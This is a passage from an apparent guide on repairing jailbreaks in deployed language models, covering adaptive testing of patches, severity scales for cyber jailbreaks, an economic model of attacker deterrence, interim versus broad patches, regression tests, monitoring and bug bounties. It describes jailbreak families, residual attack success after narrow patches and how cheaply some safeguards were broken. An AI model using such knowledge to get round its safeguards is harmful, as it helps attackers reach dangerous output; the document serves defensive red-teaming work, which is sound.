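- Time: hours of skilled human work as well as computing time, since 800 automated queries and 800 handwritten prompts are very different amounts of effort.
- Knowledge of the patch: whether the attacker knew that it existed, how it worked, or which examples the developer had used to build it.
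- Stopping rule: whether the search ended at the first success, at a fixed limit, or when new attempts stopped helping.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts. Jain and colleagues' curve was still rising when they stopped, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. A single percentage would hide that difference. A long search can also find attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to raise its score against one defence by repeating a phrase, and the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

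The tester should also note whether each new attack belongs to the family that the patch was meant to block, because an unrelated method needs a different fix. It helps to run one search that starts from the reported attack and varies its settings, and another with no limits on method.

The developer can add the new attacks to the permanent collection. If the developer changes the patch in response to them, the final round of adaptive testing has to come after the last change.

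## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

No test can rule out every attack in an open-ended family, so after testing, the developer still has to choose between releasing the patch, improving it and restricting the model in the meantime. The choice depends on how many kinds of help the jailbreak unlocks, how harmful that help is, and how much skill and time an attacker needs. It also depends on how quickly the developer would notice and stop a new variant, and on how many harmless requests the patch blocks.

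### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, it said the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It had started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A fuller draft was out by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it. The draft covers only cyber jailbreaks, which it places on a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

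- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. A zero here ends the assessment at CJS-0.
- Breadth is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
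- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if, for example, a single output is very dangerous, the weakness is linked with other unrepaired ones, or no repair will be available soon. The last reason could apply to many-shot jailbreaking and bijection learning, which exploit an ability that developers can't easily remove.

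Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as a prompt that "unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors". The description doesn't specify how large a class has to be, and Poireault reports that the partners' work includes finding a standard definition.

Under the draft, a behaviour's rating can also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the gain is zero. A leftover variant can therefore become less serious as other tools gain the same ability. It can also become more serious if the developer puts a more capable model behind the same safeguards, so the developer should rate it again at each upgrade.

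It is reasonable to compare a model with what attackers can get elsewhere, but the comparison can become an excuse for not fixing it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports that breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 per model, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A developer could argue that a leftover variant hardly matters if a rival's model gives the same help for $300, but if every developer argued this way, none would fix their models.

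When deciding whether a patch is enough, the developer should rate the most serious variant that still works. A narrow patch against a public prompt may lower the discoverability score, because attackers have to find another variant, but it doesn't change the scores for capability gain or breadth of tasks. Confidentiality is also weak evidence that an attack is hard to discover if other people can find a similar one within hours, as the UK institute's testers often did.

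Other scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT reflects how well it works across subjects, and FD how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak with full marks for RT and FD scores 6.65 if it affects one vendor in five and one model in ten, and 10 if it affects every tested vendor and model. The difference helps rank jailbreaks across the industry, but it is irrelevant to the one affected developer, whose users face the same danger either way.

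In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of the four criteria in the system that Anthropic called an early draft in July.

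An agreed severity scale would settle some arguments, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute the severity of reports, set their own timelines for updates and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding, even when the report comes from an established tester. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Its announcement sets no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

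### When an attack stops paying

Severity ratings leave out how quickly the developer finds and closes variants. Majumdar and Chavan, whose model of patch regions gave the time needed to close a whole family, also work out when that speed is enough to make attackers give up. In their model, an attacker and a developer race to find the same weakness. If the developer finds it first, the opportunity is gone. If the attacker does, the attacker profits until the developer repairs it. The terms are:

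- m is the rate at which the developer finds the weakness before anyone exploits it. A rate of 0.05 per day means 20 days on average.
- μ is the rate at which the developer repairs it once an attacker is using it.
- v is what the attacker gains for each day that the weakness stays usable.
- r is how fast the attacker finds the weakness per unit of effort.
- c is what each unit of effort costs the attacker.

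An attacker who puts in effort a wins the race with probability r·a / (r·a + m) and can then use the weakness for 1/μ days on average. The expected profit is:

profit = (v/μ) × r·a / (r·a + m) − c·a

The first small amount of effort brings in v·r/(m·μ) per unit and costs c. Further effort brings in less and less, so if the start doesn't pay, nothing does. Majumdar and Chavan therefore find that the attacker's best choice is to make no effort when:

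m × μ ≥ v·r/c

Suppose the attacker gains $2,000 a day, each unit of effort costs $1,000, and one unit finds the weakness at a rate of 0.01 per day. Then v·r/c is 2,000 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.02. The table shows four developers facing this attacker.

| Average time to find | Average time to repair | m × μ | Chance the attacker wins | Expected days of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 days | 0.005 | 50% | 5.0 |
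| 10 days | 10 days | 0.010 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 20 days | 5 days | 0.010 | 29% | 1.5 |
| 10 days | 5 days | 0.020 | 0% | 0 |

Halving either time lowers the attacker's chance of success by the same amount, but faster repair also limits how long the damage lasts when an attack succeeds. Only the developer who halves both times reaches the threshold.

When the developer searches better, attackers can at first try harder, because they need more effort to win the race. If the developer in the top row had taken 50 days instead of 20 to find the weakness, the attacker would have put in 4.3 units of effort instead of 5, yet would have won 68% of the time. A rise in attempts after a patch therefore does not prove that the patch has failed.

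Deterrence can also cost more than it is worth. With the repair rate fixed, Majumdar and Chavan find that full deterrence is the developer's best choice only if raising m by one unit costs no more than L·c/(2·v·r), where L is the developer's loss per day of use. If L is $100,000, that limit is $2.5 million. The developer in the top row would have to raise m from 0.05 to 0.2, so full deterrence is worthwhile only if that increase costs no more than $375,000. L includes only the developer's own loss, so a developer who ignores harm to other people will spend too little.

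The model relies on the assumptions that attackers know how fast the developer works, care only about expected profit, and commit to the cost of the search in advance. But some people jailbreak models out of curiosity or for status, and for them v may have little to do with money. Attackers may also share one discovery, which spreads its cost and makes deterrence harder. If a patch blocks one variant in two days but attackers can switch to another, the weakness is still usable, so μ has to measure the time until the whole family is blocked.

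The most important assumption is that the gain grows with each day of use. This fails for someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon, because the first success gives them everything. If that success is worth B, the same reasoning gives the condition m ≥ B·r/c, which does not depend on μ. With B at $20,000 and the other figures unchanged, the developer has to find the weakness within five days on average, however quickly it can make the repair afterwards.

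### A quick patch first, a broader one later

For most jailbreaks, there is a good case for releasing a narrow patch immediately, because waiting for the broader patch leaves everyone exposed to the easiest version of the attack.

The main objection is that users may take the first patch for a complete fix. A company that builds a product on the model might switch off its own filter or stop checking its logs because the developer has announced that the jailbreak no longer works. The announcement can also help attackers. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build a software exploit by studying a security patch. Similarly, they can learn from news of a narrow jailbreak patch which method used to work and may be worth varying.

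Both problems are manageable if the developer calls the patch interim, sets a date for the full repair and keeps looking for variants until then. If the developer misses that date, someone senior should have to decide whether to extend it or restrict the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 classifier was a quick repair. The company promised to reduce false positives and to keep updating its classifiers as it learns about new jailbreak techniques, but it gave no date for either.

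The objection about irreversible harm is much stronger. If one success could help someone kill many people, a patch that leaves most of the attack family working is not acceptable, even as a stopgap. But a quick repair can be broad. The developer can switch off the capability, limit it to vetted users or set the filter to block anything doubtful, then relax the restriction as the repair improves. Harmless users lose some access in the meantime, which is the right tradeoff when a mistake can't be undone.

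### Keeping the repair working

Regression tests check that what used to work still does. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. Replaying the public prompt before release would have exposed the problem. Developers should run the permanent collection of attacks after every change to the model, filters, system prompt, tools or maximum input length.

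The test needs a threshold for failure. Suppose the developer has accepted that an attack configuration succeeds on 0.5% of tries and reruns it 100 times after each update. If a single success counts as a failure, the test will raise a false alarm 39% of the time when nothing has changed, and staff will learn to ignore it. If the threshold is three successes, false alarms fall to about 1.4%, and if the attack's success rate rises to 10%, the test will still detect the change more than 99% of the time. People should read every harmful answer even when the test passes, since one may be much worse than the rest.

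Monitoring can find variants that nobody put in the collection, but only in conversations that somebody checks. Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic has begun public testing of a system for these customers, which flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. A developer can measure how well monitoring works by having a tester use a held-out variant on the live product without warning the monitoring team. The days the team takes to notice the variant, and then to close it, give rough values for m and μ.

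Outside reports are the other way to learn of variants. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for researchers, bounties, and a centre that passes each report to every developer concerned. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an existing agreement among member firms to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, so one member's report can warn the others.

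Developers should pay bounties for variants of fixed jailbreaks, because these are direct evidence that a fix was too narrow. If a bounty programme treats a variant as a duplicate of a closed report, researchers have no reason to submit it. The payment could depend on how many test requests the variant unlocks that no other known variant still unlocks, which would reward a new template or code much more than a trivial rewording. The programme should also pay for variants sent with the original report, because paying only after the fix would tempt researchers to report one variant and save the others.

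### What to say about a fix

A public statement should let readers tell an interim patch from a full repair, and a test of one configuration from a test of the family. With invented figures, it might read:

"An interim filter went live on 4 May. The reported attack worked on 60% of tries before the change and on none of 300 tries after it. We also ran 36 configurations of the same method, including 11 we had not used to build the filter. At least one of the 36 still worked on 70% of test requests. The filter blocks 3% of harmless requests that resemble the attack, up from 2%. We did not test conversations of more than ten turns. We expect to release a broader repair on 17 May."

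Some developers will hesitate to publish the 70% figure because attackers could infer from it that searching is worthwhile. They could reasonably withhold it until the broader repair is out and share it with government testers and large customers in the meantime, but this concern doesn't justify leaving out the word "interim".

### A worked decision with invented figures

Suppose the developer in that statement is choosing between the narrow filter and the broader repair. All the figures here are invented.

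| | No patch | Narrow patch | Broad patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to build | – | 2 | 15 |
| ASR of the reported configuration | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual coverage | 85% | 70% | 12% |
| Harmless requests like the attack that are blocked | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Extra harmless requests blocked per day | 0 | 100 | 2,500 |

After the narrow patch, an attacker who can try every configuration still succeeds on 70% of requests. The narrow patch does block fewer extra harmless requests for each point of coverage it removes, about 7 a day compared with about 34 for the broad patch.

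The result therefore depends on how many attackers search the whole family. Suppose attackers make 100 harmful requests a day, using only the reported prompt for 80 of them and trying the whole family for the other 20. Without a patch, they get 65 harmful answers a day (80 × 60% + 20 × 85%). The table shows the total harmful answers over the first 30 days in two cases, one where the copiers give up once their prompt stops working and one where half of them start searching.

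| Plan | Harmful answers if copiers give up | Harmful answers if half start searching | Extra harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1,950 | 1,950 | 0 |
| Narrow only | 522 | 1,306 | 2,800 |
| Broad only | 1,011 | 1,083 | 37,500 |
| Narrow, then broad | 348 | 784 | 38,800 |

Over the month, releasing only the narrow patch leads to fewer harmful answers than waiting for the broad one if copiers give up, but more if half of them start searching. Releasing the narrow patch first and then the broad one leads to the fewest harmful answers in either case. Compared with the narrow patch alone, releasing both blocks 36,000 more harmless requests and prevents 174 to 522 harmful answers, or one for every 69 to 207 extra harmless requests blocked.

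If the jailbreak yields only spam that any free model would write, that is a poor trade, and the developer could keep the narrow patch. If it yields working exploits against widely used software, the developer should release both patches. If the answers could help someone make a weapon capable of mass killing, none of these plans is acceptable, because each allows at least 130 harmful answers before any patch is ready. The developer should switch the capability off on the first day and restore it only for vetted users, because even the broad patch would let 12% of requests through.
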